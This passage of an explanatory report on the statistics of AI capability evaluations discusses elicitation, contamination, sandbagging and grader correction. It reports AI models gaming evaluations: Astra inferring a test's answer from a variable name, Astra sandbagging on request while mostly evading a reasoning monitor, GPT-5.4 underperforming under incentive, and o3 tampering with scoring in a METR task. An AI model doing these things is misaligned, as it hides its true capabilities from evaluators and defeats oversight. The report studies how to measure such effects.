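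One such flaw is weak elicitation, in which the evaluators' instructions, tools or time limits fail to draw out an ability the model has. OpenAI therefore describes its results as lower bounds. Refusals have the same effect. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% with refusals counted as successes, against a threshold of 80%. Sampling error on 60 questions is at most about 12 points either way at the lower score, less than half the 27-point effect of refusals. Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper limit, and testing a version of the model trained not to refuse can show how much of the gap is real ability.

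Contamination usually pushes the score up. If a share c of the prompts has leaked and the model always solves those, a model with a true success rate of s has an expected score of s + c(1 − s). With s = 40% and c = 10%, that is 46%, enough to move the model across the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser-engine vulnerabilities into attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published vulnerability and used it instead. OpenAI responded with a set of vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended, which is more useful than adding old ones.

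A test can also leak its answers in other ways. In a protein-binding test, the model had to pick out working proteins from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some interim versions of Astra inferred from a variable name in the test environment that only one did, and OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

Evaluators often choose prompts because they are available. CVE-Bench, a public set of vulnerabilities in web applications, has 40 challenges, but OpenAI ran only 34 of them for GPT-5.4 because of technical difficulties. If a model scored 80% on those 34, its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 68% to 83%, depending on the missing six. Nobody can compute a similar range for how the model would score on operating systems or other software that an attacker might target, and OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark is only a limited measure of cyber risk.

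Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately failed. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment measures what Astra can do on request and is not evidence that it underperforms by choice. But if a model did underperform by choice in a real evaluation, the interval would not reflect it.

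In an earlier test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 6 points when the model had an incentive to underperform. When it had no explicit goal, it did not underperform. The 6-point drop is larger than the running example's 5-point margin.

When evaluators can estimate the maximum size of a systematic error, they should extend the affected end of the interval by that amount. If weak elicitation might hide up to 5 points of ability, the running example's upper end rises from 48.0% to 53.0%. If they can't estimate a maximum, their verdict has to rest partly on other evidence, however many prompts they use.

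### Correcting for the grader

Evaluators can measure and correct grading errors more easily than the others. Two numbers describe a grader. Its sensitivity is the probability that it marks a true success as a success, and its specificity is the probability that it marks a true failure as a failure. Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 95% and the true score is s. The expected graded score, r, has two parts:

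1. True successes make up a share s of the attempts, and the grader accepts 90% of them, which contributes 0.90s.
2. True failures make up a share 1 − s, and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of them, which contributes 0.05(1 − s).

Adding the parts gives r = 0.05 + 0.85s. A true score of 40% therefore reads as 39%. Solving for s gives the corrected score, which in general is

s = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

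The grader's errors nearly cancel when the true score is 40%, but not at much higher or lower scores. A true score of 90% is measured as 81.5%, and a true score of 2% as 6.7%. A model that never succeeds scores 5%, so evaluators who use this grader's uncorrected scores could never rule out a capability at a 5% threshold.

The correction also makes the result less precise. It divides r by 0.85, so it multiplies the variance by 1/0.85² = 1.38. If grading errors leave the variance of the score about the same, evaluators need about 38% more prompts, even when they know the grader's error rates exactly. The precise increase depends on how the errors fall. For a 5-point margin and 80% power in the running example:

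| Attempts per prompt | Grading errors | Prompts, perfect grader | Prompts, this grader | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 754 | 1,034 | 37% |
| 10 | independent for each attempt | 528 | 556 | 5% |
| 10 | repeated for all attempts at a prompt | 528 | 765 | 45% |

Repeated attempts average out a grader's random errors, but not the errors from a faulty marking scheme that rejects the same correct answer every time. Such consistent errors are probably more common when software or a language model does the grading.

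Evaluators also have to estimate the two error rates, usually by having experts regrade some of the answers. With 100 true successes and 100 true failures, the standard errors are 3.0 points for the sensitivity and 2.2 for the specificity. Together they add about 2.1 points of standard error to the corrected score. This exceeds the 1.8-point limit that applied to an uncertain threshold, so no number of prompts would give 80% power for a 5-point margin. Regrading four times as many answers would halve the added error to about 1.0 points. The regraded answers should come from many different prompts, because a grader's mistakes tend to cluster within prompts.

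The error rates must also apply to the model under test. A stronger model may find valid solutions that the marking scheme doesn't anticipate, which lowers the sensitivity, or ways to fool the grader, which lowers the specificity. According to OpenAI, METR found that o3 had successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, and METR counted those runs as failures. For SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably identify the cause of a vulnerability and added a second AI agent to check each solution. Evaluators need to measure that agent's own sensitivity and specificity before they can correct the score.
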